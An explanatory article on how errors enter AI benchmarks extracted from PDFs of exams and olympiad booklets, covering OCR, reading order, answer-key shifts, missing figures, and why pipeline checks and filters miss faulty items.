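# Errors in benchmarks extracted from PDFs, and how to audit them

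## What is a machine-extracted benchmark, and what counts as an error in it?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks reuse questions written for people in school exams, licensing papers, contest booklets and textbooks, and much of this material is in PDFs. A machine-extracted benchmark is built by software that finds the questions and answers in those files and converts them to a uniform format. The software makes mistakes, and some of the original papers contain mistakes too. The largest of these datasets are too big for anyone to read in full, so an unknown number of faulty questions remain and count towards every published score.

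### Items, reference answers and graders

A benchmark is a set of items, each consisting of a question, its reference answer, and any figure or passage a reader needs. The reference answer, or key, is the stored answer used to grade responses. It is a letter in a multiple-choice item and may be a number or a full worked solution in a contest problem.

The grader, which can be a few lines of code or another AI model, compares the model's answer with the key. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Taiwan's national examinations. Each model must end its response with its chosen letter inside a box marker, and a short program reads the letter. A response with no readable letter counts as wrong. Many of the olympiad problems in *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) call for a proof, so OpenAI's GPT-5 grades the answers. It receives the problem,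 the official solution and the model's attempt, and awards marks on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7. A score of 6 or 7 counts as correct.

A benchmark score is usually the number of accepted answers divided by the number of items. Broken items count as much as sound ones, and answers are checked only against the key. If the key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets 0 for it, and a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key gets 1.

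### Why builders leave the reading to software

The main reason for extracting benchmarks by machine is scale. Wen and colleagues extracted 30,676 problems and solutions from 1,595 PDF volumes of olympiad booklets, which contained more than 25,000 pages from 47 countries. Huang and colleagues started with 13,812 exam papers from fifteen years, parsed 11,621 of them and extracted 629,343 raw items. After merging duplicates and filtering the rest, they published 255,854 four-option questions in 148 subjects. They later withdrew 2,180, so their scores are based on 253,674.

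Official olympiad papers also come with official answers. Earlier olympiad sets often relied on solutions that users posted to the online forum Art of Problem Solving, which need a lot of cleaning. For *Omni-MATH* (2024), four annotators compared 1,100 stored answers with the forum replies they came from, and only 888 of the questions remained. Wen and colleagues used national booklets because the problem-setters had written the solutions. These booklets come in 17 languages, including Mongolian, Macedonian and Korean, so it would be hard to assemble a team that could type them all by hand.

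People can still read every item by hand in a smaller benchmark. The Omni-MATH team hired two annotators to go through all 4,481 questions, and removed 53. Larger sets take far longer. If an expert needs five minutes for a Taiwanese exam question and half an hour for an olympiad problem, the exam set takes about 21,000 hours, more than ten working years for one person, and MathNet takes about 15,000. Half an hour is probably too short for an olympiad problem, since the reader has to follow a proof and ideally check it. For FrontierMath, a much harder set that mathematicians wrote by hand, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a researcher in the right field needs multiple hours to solve a typical problem.

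Finding reviewers with the right expertise adds to the expense of an audit. MMLU, a widely used set of about 14,000 exam-style questions, covers 57 subjects, and Taiwan's exams range from pharmacology to maritime navigation. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes manual review of every item in sets like MMLU as prohibitively expensive.

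### Kinds of error

Truong and colleagues sort flawed questions into three groups, which make a good starting point.

An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, but its key allows for only one. In an item from GSM8K, a hand-written set of grade-school word problems, Ezra reads twice as many books in an hour as Ahmed. Ezra has read 300 this hour and decides to read 150 more. How many have they read altogether? The key is 675, assuming Ahmed also keeps reading and finishes with half of Ezra's total. If Ahmed stops at 150, the answer is 600.

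One type of error is a wrong reference answer. In another GSM8K item, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300 for a carnival, which totals $2,180. The reference answer is 2280 because the solution adds 400 instead of the last 300.

In a grader error, the question and the answer key are fine, but the grader rejects a right answer. Truong and colleagues found a grader that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Grader errors can outweigh every other kind of error. Huang and colleagues found that the same model scored 20.8% on one civics subject when a program searched its free-form text for an option letter, and 93.9% when the model had to put the letter in a box.

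This division is too coarse for questions extracted from PDFs, as Truong and colleagues' own examples show. One econometrics item in MMLU begins "Consider an identical situation to that of question 21", but there is no question 21. They file it under "incorrect answer key" and correctly note that the option "There is insufficient information" would now be the right answer. But if an auditor changed the key to that option, the item would be consistent and no longer test any econometrics. A chemistry item in the same group has a hint about exponential relaxation in the slot for the first option, which moves every real option down one place and leaves the key pointing at the wrong one. The key was correct until a person or program misplaced the hint. Repairing either item starts with the original document.

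It helps to treat missing context as a separate class of error, in which an item lacks a figure, a passage or an earlier part of the question. Of the 2,180 items that Huang and colleagues withdrew, 85.8% refer to an absent figure, for example by asking which muscle is marked with an asterisk, and another 7.0% continue a group of questions. Builders can keep this context by planning for it. *CombiGraph-Vis* (2025), a set of 1,135 problems from Iran's informatics olympiad, stores shared text in its own field, such as the definition of a "counting table" that three consecutive questions rely on.

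Errors also differ in where they began. A source error was already in the original document, and official exam papers contain such errors. Ofqual (2025), the exams regulator for England, received 93 reports of errors in assessment materials for the summer 2025 GCSEs, AS and A levels, which had 1,430 standard question papers. Not all of the reported errors could have affected students. Ofqual also fined the exam board Cambridge OCR £270,000 over 12 errors in physics papers and mark schemes that reached more than 14,000 students. Those errors came to light between April and October, so a PDF downloaded in July may well lack some of the corrections. In Taiwan, the authorities had voided 5,430 of the extracted questions, and Huang and colleagues dropped them.

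An extraction error is one that people or software introduce while turning a document into a benchmark item. It can be as small as one character. In one question from ThaiExam, a set of Thai exam questions, the task is to count the nouns in a passage. The answer is seven, but the options in the dataset are 4, 5, 6, 3 and 8, probably because optical character recognition (OCR, software that turns an image of a page into text) misread the Thai numeral seven as the similar-looking three. CombiGraph-Vis separates conversion errors from translators' and annotators' slips, such as two swapped options, but "extraction error" covers both here because both happen between the document and the item.

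The wrong part of an item can also be its whole solution. Wen and colleagues' appendix of sample items includes a problem from a Saudi team selection test. Fatima puts 2,013 different numbers in order. Asma may name any two positions, and Fatima tells her the two numbers there without saying which is which. How many questions does Asma need to be sure of the order? The solution printed below is for a different problem. It gives the answer 28 and goes on to discuss Bibi, Alex and three lists of subsets. The right answer to Asma's problem is 1,342. One question about two positions never settles which number goes where, so her questions must link every position, directly or through another position, to at least two others. The way to do this with the fewest questions is to make 671 groups of three positions and ask two questions about each group. A model that works this out gets no credit unless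 the AI grader overrules the reference solution. The most likely cause is that the extraction software paired the problem with a solution from elsewhere in the booklet.

A wrong reference answer can come from the source document or from the extraction. Cambridge OCR's mark scheme itself had errors. In the Taiwanese set, a shift of one cell in the answer grid gave each question its neighbour's answer until the builders noticed. Often you can't tell from the item alone which happened. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. One key listed three sampling methods with the first two in the wrong order, which could be an examiner's mistake or a copyist's. The researchers had to check the original exam materials to confirm the error.

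How a reviewer can find an error also depends on where it began. Someone who cannot solve the problem can still find an extraction error by comparing the item with the PDF page. That comparison misses every source error, because the item copies the page faithfully, and only a person or model that solves the problem will notice the mistake. Grader errors do not appear in the item at all. Truong and colleagues point out that these take more effort to find, since the reviewer has to read what the models wrote.

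### Harmless and fatal errors

Most mistakes in an extracted question do not matter. A fatal error is one that makes a correct answer score as wrong, or leaves the question without a single correct answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* also uses the term "fatal error" for a hand-written problem set, where an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026.

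The size of a conversion slip is a poor guide to whether it makes an item wrong. CombiGraph-Vis gives two examples using the symbol for the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. If the converter writes it as C(*n*, *k*), only the notation changes and the item is still correct. If the converter drops the brackets and adds a fraction bar, the symbol becomes *n* divided by *k*. With *n* = 5 and *k* = 2, the value changes from 10 to 2.5. Wen and colleagues give the size of MathNet as 30,676 in their text and 30,767 in a table, which is harmless, but the same slip in a reference answer would make the item wrong.

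The CombiGraph-Vis team grades severity on five levels:

| Level | Example | Fatal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No issues | punctuation or spacing only | no |
| 2. Minor | C(*n*, *k*) for the usual symbol | no |
| 3. Moderate | a variable's range is missing but easy to infer | normally not |
| 4. Major | a contradiction, missing data, or a false step in the solution | usually |
| 5. Critical | an unreadable figure that the question needs, or a key that contradicts the solution | yes |

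The last column is not theirs, and it needs hedging because whether an error is fatal depends partly on the grader. At level 4, for example, a worked solution can contain a false step and still arrive at the right number. A grader that compares only final answers will never be affected by the false step, but one that judges a proof against the whole reference solution, as in MathNet, might be.

Some faults also raise scores. Huang and colleagues removed 1,198 items because the correct option was far longer than the wrong ones, so a model could pick it by length. This fault is not fatal by the definition above, since each item has one correct answer and a correct key, but the items still measure the wrong thing.

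### An error rate needs a definition

A statement like "5% of the questions are wrong" means little unless you know how the errors were found and what counted as one. GSM8K has at least three reported error rates. *KisMATH* (2025) sampled 1,000 GSM8K test questions at random and found errors through cases where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key. Truong and colleagues reused an earlier human annotation of 997 questions, then inspected the first 100 themselves and also counted grader errors.

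| Count | What counted as an error | Bad items | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KisMATH* | ambiguous question or wrong key, found through disagreement with o3 | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Earlier annotation in Truong and colleagues | ambiguous question or wrong key | 88 of 997 | 8.8% |
| Inspection by Truong and colleagues | the same, plus grader errors | about 30 of 100 | about 30% |

Grader errors make up about 28 of the 30 in the last row. Without them the rate falls to roughly 2%, which is close to KisMATH's but far below 8.8%, even though all three counts then use the same two categories. That gap presumably comes partly from how hard each team looked for errors and partly from how charitably reviewers read loosely worded questions. The reported figures are also inconsistent in places. A Stanford AI Lab post about this research gives a rate of 5% and a count of 88 bad questions in the same sentence.

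The Taiwanese exam set has the same problem to a greater degree. Many questions recur over the years, and Huang and colleagues compared the official keys across 31,312 groups of repeats. The keys agreed in 99.91% of the groups. Only two of the 27 apparent conflicts were real, or about one group in 16,000, and 14 of the others came from missing figures. The set therefore has almost no errors if "error" means that two official keys contradict each other. Counting questions that nobody could answer from the text provided gives a rate more than a hundred times as high, because the 2,180 withdrawn items make up 0.85% of the published set. The agreement rate also misses any question for which the ministry printed the same wrong key twice.

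## How do errors get in between the PDF and the finished question?

Software turns a PDF into benchmark items in several steps, each working from the output of the previous one. If a program misreads a character at the start, the mistake ends up in the finished item unless a later step corrects it.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a short version of such a pipeline in *FMC* to collect olympiad problems to translate into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A crawler downloaded PDFs from the website IMOmath, covering 11 international and 42 national or regional contests between 1959 and 2011. Mathpix, a commercial OCR service that specialises in formulas, turned the pages into text. Regular expressions (text search patterns) then extracted 6,980 problems. Longer pipelines also put the text in reading order, pair questions with answers, attach figures, ask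 a language model to tidy the notation, and sometimes translate the result.

### Reading the characters

Most digital PDFs have a text layer of stored characters that a program can copy without looking at the page image. Copying them can introduce errors because a PDF mainly stores instructions for drawing. An exponent, for example, is typically an ordinary digit drawn smaller and a little higher than its neighbours. A program that copies the characters and ignores their size and position turns 10⁹ into 109.

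The text layer can also contain codes that mean nothing outside the document. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, leaves a range of numbers called the Private Use Area for font makers to use as they like. Taiwan's Ministry of Examination uses five of these numbers for the circled markers in front of answer options. The markers look right in the PDF, but Huang and colleagues found that a program copying the text gets codes it can only display as empty boxes. The five codes are still different from one another, so a short lookup table can map them back to A to E. Without the table, a program that splits the options at "A", "B" and so on can't separate them. Three failures took up most of the team's engineering effort: private-use markers, stray numbers mistaken for question numbers, and shifted answer grids.

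Cleaning up the extracted text can also introduce errors. Programs often normalise text, which means replacing different codes for the same character with a single one. Huang and colleagues use a Unicode normalisation form called NFC because the more aggressive form, NFKC, would remove distinctions that the exam papers rely on. For example, NFKC replaces the raised digit ² with an ordinary 2.

Scanned pages need OCR. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, digitised all 1,051 problems set from 1938 to 2024 in the Putnam Competition, an American university mathematics contest. Most of the older problems were available only as scans of four printed books. The team cropped each problem by hand, rejoined problems that ran over a page break, and used Mathpix to convert the images to LaTeX, a typesetting notation for mathematics. They then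 typeset the LaTeX and compared the result with the book.

Even with so much manual work, Mathpix commonly left errors that a further filter had to correct:

- It confused the letter l with the digit 1, and the digit 0 with the letter O.
- It mixed up commas and points in decimals from European sources.
- It split subscripts in the wrong place.
- It added stray formatting commands that set text in upright type.

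Stray formatting is usually harmless, but a badly split subscript can change the problem. If the "+1" in *x*ₙ₊₁ moves out of the subscript, the next term of a sequence becomes the current term plus one.

Decimal commas are hard to repair with a rule. "1,250" means one and a quarter in a German paper and one thousand two hundred and fifty in an American one. A filter that changes every comma between digits to a decimal point fixes the German number, but it also turns the coordinates (3,5) into 3.5. Hao and colleagues had volunteers check every item after running the filter, which is feasible for a thousand problems.

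Some pipelines skip the text layer and give the page image to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images as well as text. Such a model can write things that are not on the page. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a text page for which one configuration of Mistral OCR 4.1 invented a table of percentages. An older scoring method gave this output 98.6 out of 100, the same score as an output without the invented table.

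### One lost exponent

In a constructed example, an exam question reads "How many positive divisors has 2¹⁰?" The divisors are 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., 1,024, so the key is 11. The pipeline then loses the superscript formatting, and the question becomes "How many positive divisors has 210?" Since 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, each divisor either includes or leaves out each of the four primes. The correct answer is now 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, but the key is still 11.

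The question still reads well and is about as hard as before, but its answer key is now wrong. A model can score only by answering 11, which it might do if the original was in its training data or if it guessed that an exponent was missing.

Several steps could turn 2¹⁰ into 210. A program could copy the text layer without looking at positions, or a vision-language model could misread the image. NFKC normalisation always does this if the author typed the exponent with Unicode's raised digits. A comparison that ignores formatting won't find the error, because both versions contain the digits 2, 1 and 0 in the same order.

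Other small slips in the same item have different effects:

| The item shows | What happened | Correct answer to the item as shown | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | nothing | 11 | 11 |
| 210 | the exponent dropped to the line | 16 | 11 |
| 2₁₀ | the exponent became a subscript | 2, reading it as "2 in base ten" | 11 |
| 21⁰ | only the last digit stayed raised | 1 | 11 |
| 2¹⁶ | 0 became 6 | 17 | 11 |
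| 2ˡᴼ | the digits became letters | 11, if the solver guesses what was meant | 11 |

Only the most visibly garbled version of the extracted expression might do no harm. Doulcet and colleagues rate an error as critical if it drops an exponent, turns an exponent into a subscript, or turns an ordinary digit into an exponent. If the item came with a worked solution, a careful reader would notice that the solution discussed powers of two, but an item with only a final answer has no such clue.

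### How often current parsers misread a page

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure parsers, the programs and models that turn page images into structured text. Neither uses exam papers specifically.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced PureDocBench. Its 1,475 pages are invoices, contracts, medical records and other documents that language models wrote as web pages, so the researchers had the exact source text. Each page comes as a clean image, a digitally degraded image and a recapture, such as a phone photo of a printout. The researchers tested 58 models and scored each from 0 to 100 on text, formulas and tables. The best model averaged 79.69 over the three versions, and the mean across all models was 63.84.

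The best model, TeleOCR, scored 87.16 on clean pages, and the mean score was about 69. Scores on recaptured pages were 11.61 points lower on average, partly because some images were unreadable. Reviewers found the text in 83 of the 1,475 recaptures too unclear to verify. Formulas were hard even on clean pages, where the best formula score was 82.33.

These numbers measure similarity, so a score of 87 does not mean that 13% of the facts are wrong. *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) describes a table in which a parser had turned 1.12 into 112 and −2.8 into 2.8. Each error changed a single character and barely lowered the score, while harmless differences in how the parser wrote the column headings lowered it much more. Three people rated 518 extracted tables for the study. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with TEDS, a common similarity score that PureDocBench also uses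 for tables, and of 0.93 with the ratings of the best language model judge.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* gives examples of parsing mistakes that are useful to someone building an exam benchmark. One model read the thickness notation "δ3–δ50" as "53-550", misreading each δ as a 5. Another turned a subscript *t* in an actuarial formula into division by *t*. A third changed a total on a shipping document from 426,370 to 420,370 dollars, even though the same page gave the correct amount in words. Elsewhere a percent sign became a digit, a pressure value shifted by six orders of magnitude, and a minus sign appeared inside an exponential. In one case a model relabelled an answer choice, which can make a multiple-choice question's answer key wrong because the key is a letter.

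Some of these errors depend on the page image. Gemini 3.1 Pro read a growth figure of +11% as 112% on a page with simulated uneven lighting, but read it correctly in the other two versions. The model that added the minus sign had copied the formula correctly from the clean page. A builder who tests a parser on a few clean pages may therefore miss the errors it makes on an old photocopy.

Doulcet and colleagues count errors directly. Their test covers 4,317 pages, and they sort mistakes by what they would do to a reader. A critical error can mislead, such as a wrong digit or a flipped negation. A major error leaves a visible gap, such as a missing value. A minor error keeps the meaning. The table gives the average number of errors per page for some of the 35 commercial parsers and vision-language models in the comparison:

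| System | Critical | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 0.63 | 1.85 | 3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.45 | 4.02 |
| GPT-6.1 terra (low) | 0.78 | 1.50 | 4.29 |
| Gemini 4 argon (low) | 1.26 | 2.38 | 4.12 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 1.64 | 2.77 | 5.28 |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 | 2.02 | 2.61 | 4.97 |
| Mistral OCR 4.1 (annotation) | 7.13 | 5.13 | 5.01 |

LlamaParse has the lowest rate of critical errors, but it is made by LlamaIndex, which employs the researchers and designed the scoring. The figures also combine ordinary text with tables, charts and forms, and most exam papers rarely include charts or forms. An exam page without them would probably have fewer errors, unless it was full of formulas. Even the best systems on the market make a misleading error on more than half of the pages, if the errors are spread evenly. Benchmarks from earlier years relied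 on older parsers.

The effect of a misread character also depends on where it is. Doulcet and colleagues rate confusions such as l for 1 or O for 0 as major in running text, where a reader can usually work out the word, but critical in an identifier such as a reference number. Formulas are more like reference numbers, since nothing around a digit shows what it should have been.

### Putting the text in order

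A parser can read every character correctly and still produce nonsense when an exam paper has two columns, as many do. Suppose question 3 is on the left and question 8 is at the same height on the right. A program that reads straight across joins the first line of question 3 to the first line of question 8, and so on down the page. Doulcet and colleagues call this the classic layout failure and rate it as critical, although it is easy to see.

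Smaller errors are harder to spot. A parser may lose the part of a sentence that continues at the top of the next column, or insert a footnote into the middle of a sentence. If the lost text held the last condition of a problem ("and *n* is odd"), the remaining text may still be a grammatical question, but with a different answer.

Parsers vary a lot in how well they recover reading order, and overall rankings can fail to show this. PureDocBench scores reading order separately and leaves it out of the overall result. GLM-5.3-Flash has the best overall average of the 58 models but scores only 60.4 on reading order, against 75.1 for TeleOCR. A builder who picks the top-ranked parser may get worse reading order than the runner-up would have given.

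### Cutting pages into questions

Once the text is in order, a program has to find where each question starts. It usually looks for a number at the beginning of a line, but other numbers can appear there. In the Taiwanese papers these were often legal article numbers and drug dosages. If a line break falls inside "Article 12", the next line starts with 12 and looks like a new question. Huang and colleagues call these phantom questions.

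To deal with phantoms, they required question numbers to keep increasing and threw out any paper whose stated number of questions differed from the number the program found.

A stray number could get past both rules if it is the next one in sequence. Suppose question 11 mentions Article 12, and the "12" falls at the start of a line. The program starts a false question 12 there, then treats the real question 12 as more text because its number is no longer an increase. The total number of questions is still correct. Another filter would normally remove both damaged items, though, because it drops any item that does not have exactly four answer options.

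A rule based on the number of questions works only if each exam paper states that number or the number never changes. In the early years of the Putnam Competition, each half of the paper had six to eight problems, and later each half had five or six.

It is sometimes unclear what counts as a single question. The first problem in the second half of the 1938 Putnam paper tells candidates to take either part (i), about determinants, or part (ii), about polynomials. Hao and colleagues keep it as one item, and the model they describe chose part (ii). An earlier dataset, Putnam-AXIOM, split four multipart problems into separate rows, so its 522 entries correspond to 518 problems in Hao and colleagues' set. Either choice is defensible, but splitting is an error when part (b) relies on a definition in part (a), as with the econometrics item in MMLU that refers to a missing question 21. Huang and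 colleagues removed 2,876 items that continued an earlier question.

### Pairing questions with answers

Official answers often come in a separate file with its own layout. In Taiwan the key is a grid, and Huang and colleagues found that copying the grid's text does not give the answers in question order. The first answer in a row is often stuck to the row's label, so a program that discards the label can lose the answer too, which moves every later answer up one place.

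Here is a constructed example with six questions, in which the program has lost the first answer:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer | C | A | A | D | B | D |
| Stored key after the shift | A | A | D | B | D | none |

Only question 2 still has the right key, because question 3 happens to have the same answer. If the four letters are equally common and in random order, about a quarter of the keys will still be right by chance. In a paper with 80 questions, roughly 60 keys would be wrong, and a model that answered every question correctly would score about 25%.

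The shift leaves the set of answer letters almost unchanged, so the counts of A, B, C and D look normal. Huang and colleagues noticed it only when they checked individual questions against their own knowledge of the subject. Their program now pairs answers with questions by their coordinates on the page, and it uses the spacing of the grid to set how far a letter may be from its column.

Vision-language models make similar mistakes with other layouts. On a warped price quotation in PureDocBench, 40% of the payment was due when the hardware arrived and 20% when the customer accepted the project. One model matched the 20% to the hardware's arrival.

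Pairing is harder still when the answer is a worked solution several pages away from the problem. This is probably why MathNet stores the Saudi olympiad problem with the solution to a different problem. Some collections have no answers to pair. Xie and colleagues extracted only problem statements and relied on the language model that translated them into Lean to work out any missing answers. If one of those answers is wrong, the mistake is in the model's mathematics rather than in the extraction from the PDF.

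### Attaching figures

The simplest way to handle a figure is to drop it, and a text-only benchmark has little choice. The item is then sound only if the question makes sense without the picture. Huang and colleagues removed 6,113 items that depended on a figure before publishing. They later withdrew another 2,180, mostly for the same reason, from 97 of the 148 subjects, including 277 from dentistry, 166 from electronics and 142 from diagnostic radiology. Because these errors cluster in certain subjects, they hardly change a model's average over the whole set, but the model's radiology score may be well off.

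A question can become unanswerable when its figure is missing. Between 2014 and 2019, exam papers on mechanical ventilation included six questions that asked, in the same words, which mode of ventilation the figure below shows. Each had new options, and the six have three different keys. Without the figures, the questions differ only in their options, and a solver has to guess.

Keeping the figures can also introduce errors, because the program has to decide which picture belongs to which question. It can easily assign a picture to the wrong question if the picture sits between two questions or at the top of the next page. Hao and colleagues avoided this by cropping each problem together with its diagram by hand.

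### Rewriting and translating

Many builders use a language model to turn the raw text into clean LaTeX, and this can repair damage. A good model will often detect that "210" is wrong if the solution refers to powers of two. If it changes the answer key to 16 instead of correcting the number, the question is still sound but differs from the one in the exam. The risk is that the model rewrites things that were correct.

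Models sometimes change text they are asked to copy. Horn and Keuper asked Gemini 3 Flash to find particular tables in a parser's output and return them word for word, and it occasionally made small changes, for example to the spacing. They therefore used its reply only to locate each table and had a simple program copy the passage from the parser's output. A benchmark builder could extract questions the same way, with the model marking where each question begins and ends and ordinary code copying the text. This prevents the model from changing numbers, but it also means the model can't correct numbers the parser got wrong.

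Simple programs make rewriting errors too. In one experiment, Hao and colleagues replaced the variable names in models' solutions with longer ones. In a problem from 1989, the variable *a* became "coefalpha", but so did the article "a", so the text began "coefalpha randomly chosen point" instead of "a randomly chosen point". Models that had to continue such a text sometimes changed the word back to "a" without noting the change.

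Translation adds a risk of error because the translator has to understand the question. Taiwan's official calendar counts from 1912, so year 115 is 2026. When Huang and colleagues tested models on other tasks, Llama 3.3 70B converted a bare "115" to 2027. Mistral Large gave an unrelated date, but got it right when the text named the calendar. Translation could therefore put a plausible but wrong year in a question about a legal deadline. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping their questions in Chinese. Human translators also make mistakes, such as the swapped options in the Iranian olympiad set.

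Xie and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, to translate problems into Lean. Lean accepted 93.39% of the translations as valid code, but only 81.74% passed a check that they meant the same as the original. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality about the angle bisectors of a triangle, and for the cases in which equality holds. The translation stated that each angle was between 0° and 180° but not that the three add up to 180°, and it left out the question about equality. It still passed both checks. Translating into ordinary English is easier, but it can drop a condition in the same way.

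### From 629,343 raw items to 255,854

Huang and colleagues are unusual in publishing a full account of what they discarded. They rejected 2,191 of the 13,812 exam papers entirely: 2,002 because the program could not parse them completely, 188 because it found no questions, and one because the download failed. The parsed papers yielded about 54 raw items each, so if the 2,002 papers were of similar length, rejecting them removed roughly 108,000 items. They preferred that to publishing papers in which some questions might have the wrong text or key.

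They then removed individual items:

| Reason for removal | Items |
|---|---|
| Reprint of an item from an earlier year | 265,736 |
| In English | 70,386 |
| Not exactly four options | 14,779 |
| Depends on a figure | 6,113 |
| Voided by the ministry | 5,430 |
| More than one option to select | 3,513 |
| Already in TMMLU+, an earlier Taiwanese benchmark | 2,948 |
| Continues an earlier question | 2,876 |
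| Correct option far longer than the others | 1,198 |
| Two identical options | 326 |
| Question text too short | 132 |
| Official keys conflict between years | 27 |
| No question text | 25 |
| **Total removed** | **373,489** |
| **Published** | **255,854** |

About 96% of the removals come from decisions about what the benchmark should contain: no reprints, no English, four options, one correct answer and no overlap with TMMLU+. Some of the 14,779 items without four options may be extraction errors, though, where the program missed an option or merged two questions.

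The voided items are a different matter. They are source errors, and the ministry had already given every candidate the marks for them.

Only the rows for identical options, very short questions and missing questions look like clear signs of garbled text. Together they contain 483 items, fewer than one in a thousand of the raw total. Two options can come out identical when the text layer loses the only difference between them, such as a bar over a letter. None of the filters in the table would remove a four-option version of the question about 210.

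## Why do the checks built into the extraction pipeline miss them?

A check in an extraction pipeline has to compare an item with something, such as the OCR text, the page image, a second copy or a fresh solution. If both contain the same error, the item passes. Some checks also cover only part of the set.

### MathNet's three checks

MathNet has one of the more thorough procedures. Wen and colleagues run the OCR model dots.ocr over every booklet. From the resulting text, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returns only the line numbers where each problem and its solution begin and end. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 receives those lines, plus some surrounding text in case the boundaries are slightly off, and writes the problem and solution in LaTeX. The team keeps the pair only if it passes a text comparison, an AI comparison with the page, and human review.

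In the text comparison, a program measures how similar the pair is to the OCR output. This should catch a sentence that GPT-4.1 made up, because nothing in the OCR output matches it. But the comparison can't catch errors in the OCR output itself. If dots.ocr reads a 6 as a 0, the 0 in the pair matches the OCR output exactly.

For the page comparison, GPT-4.1 gets screenshots of the source pages and looks for OCR errors, figures or solutions attached to the wrong problem, and solutions that stop too early. This is the only automatic check that uses the source pages.

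GPT-4.1 both extracts the problems and judges the results, but it extracts from text and sees the page image only when judging. The image gives it a real chance of noticing a character that dots.ocr misread. It is less likely to catch mistakes that come from its own habits. If it "corrects" an odd-looking condition while writing out a problem, it may well accept the corrected version when comparing it with the page.

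Finally, people review the pairs with low confidence scores. A person could notice any kind of error, but a misreading that GPT-4.1 is confident in presumably gets a high score and never reaches a reviewer. Wen and colleagues don't explain how they compute the score or what counts as low. The judge's prompt is missing from the appendix they cite for it, and the only printed prompt that asks for a confidence score is for sorting problems by topic. In their conclusion, they add that students assessed whether problems and solutions matched and were complete, but they don't say how many pairs the students read.

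The problem about Asma and Fatima's 2,013 numbers, which appears with the solution to a different problem, shows how an error can get past these checks. The text comparison can't catch it because every sentence of the wrong solution is in the booklet. The page comparison is meant to catch such mismatches, so either GPT-4.1 approved the pair, or it had doubts and a person approved it. Someone may instead have mixed up two items while preparing the paper's appendix, in which case the dataset may be fine.

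None of the checks tests whether the official solution is correct. GPT-4.1 checks whether the solution is complete and belongs to the problem, and a solution with a false step can meet both conditions.

### What official sources and a unanimity rule add

The official solutions in the booklets that countries bring to the International Mathematical Olympiad each year very probably contain fewer mistakes than forum posts, which is a good reply to the worry about wrong solutions. *MIT scientists build the world's largest collection of Olympiad-level math problems* (Gordon, 2026) describes these booklets as containing the countries' best original problems.

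A better source reduces only the errors that come from the source. One of the researchers, Navid Safaei, scanned many of the booklets by hand, and some booklets mix several languages, so OCR is as hard as it is for any other old document. The software can also attach a correct solution to the wrong problem, which makes the solution useless.

Requiring every check to pass a pair helps more when the checks can catch the same errors. Suppose OCR misreads a character in 1,000 pairs. If three independent checks each caught 80% of these errors, only about 8 bad pairs would remain. In MathNet's design, the text comparison passes all 1,000 because the items match the OCR text. If GPT-4.1 catches 80%, 200 remain, and human reviewers see only those with low scores. If 20 of the 200 score low and the reviewers catch them all, 180 bad pairs remain. The 80% is made up, but whatever the true figure, the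 rule is barely stricter on OCR errors than GPT-4.1 alone.

Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with a second benchmark, which covers everyday life in Taiwan. They kept only the questions that all three of their AI judges approved. One judge approved 99% of the questions, another 92% and the third 36%. The first two together rejected at most 9%, so the third decided nearly every outcome. Approval rates alone don't show which judge was right, because a judge could be correct to approve 99% of the questions if 99% of them are good. The team therefore tested judges on questions with errors they had deliberately inserted.

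Wen and colleagues don't report the residual error rate (the share of bad items left after checking) or how many pairs each check rejected, either in the paper or in its appendices. The error rate could be very low, but the description of the checks is not evidence of that.

### Why a filter's misses are hard to find

A filter can delete a good item or keep a bad one. Huang and colleagues worked hard to avoid deleting good items. To find questions with missing figures, they first searched for the Chinese character for "figure", but that character also begins the word for "books", so the filter deleted library-science questions about classifying books. They then searched only for phrases that point to a figure, such as "the figure below". Their filter for English-language questions took three attempts, because the first two deleted 18,634 valid medical questions whose answer options contained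 English terms.

The improved figure filter removed 6,113 items, and the team considered the problem solved. After releasing the benchmark, they checked the subjects with low scores and found more questions that nobody could answer without a picture. Some described a waveform or an ultrasound image in words and then asked what it showed. The filter missed these because it matched phrases that refer to a figure, and they contained none. The team reviewed every subject again and withdrew 2,180 more items.

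About 1,870 of the 2,180 items depended on a missing figure, so the filter had caught at most about 77% of the figure questions that reached it. The filter for questions that continue an earlier one had removed 2,876 items, and the second review found only about 150 more, so that filter caught at most about 95%. It probably did better because Taiwanese papers mark such questions with a standard phrase meaning "continuing from the previous question", while there are many ways to refer to a picture. The true percentages are probably lower, since the second review probably missed some items too.

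Wrong deletions are easy to find because they are all among the 6,113 removed items, where a question about library catalogues stands out. Missed errors stay in the published set. The 2,180 missed items made up about one in 117 of that set and nothing marked them, so the team had to go through the whole set again. Huang and colleagues expect any benchmark built this way to need a second pass.

Deleting a good question also does less damage than keeping a bad one, because it makes the benchmark only slightly smaller, while a bad question affects every score. A builder who tests a filter only by reading what it removed therefore finds only the less harmful mistakes.

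Even the second review had a limited aim. The withdrawn items were all missing a figure, a table, a passage, an attachment or an earlier question. A reviewer looking for missing material would have no reason to stop at a question that is complete but has a wrong digit.

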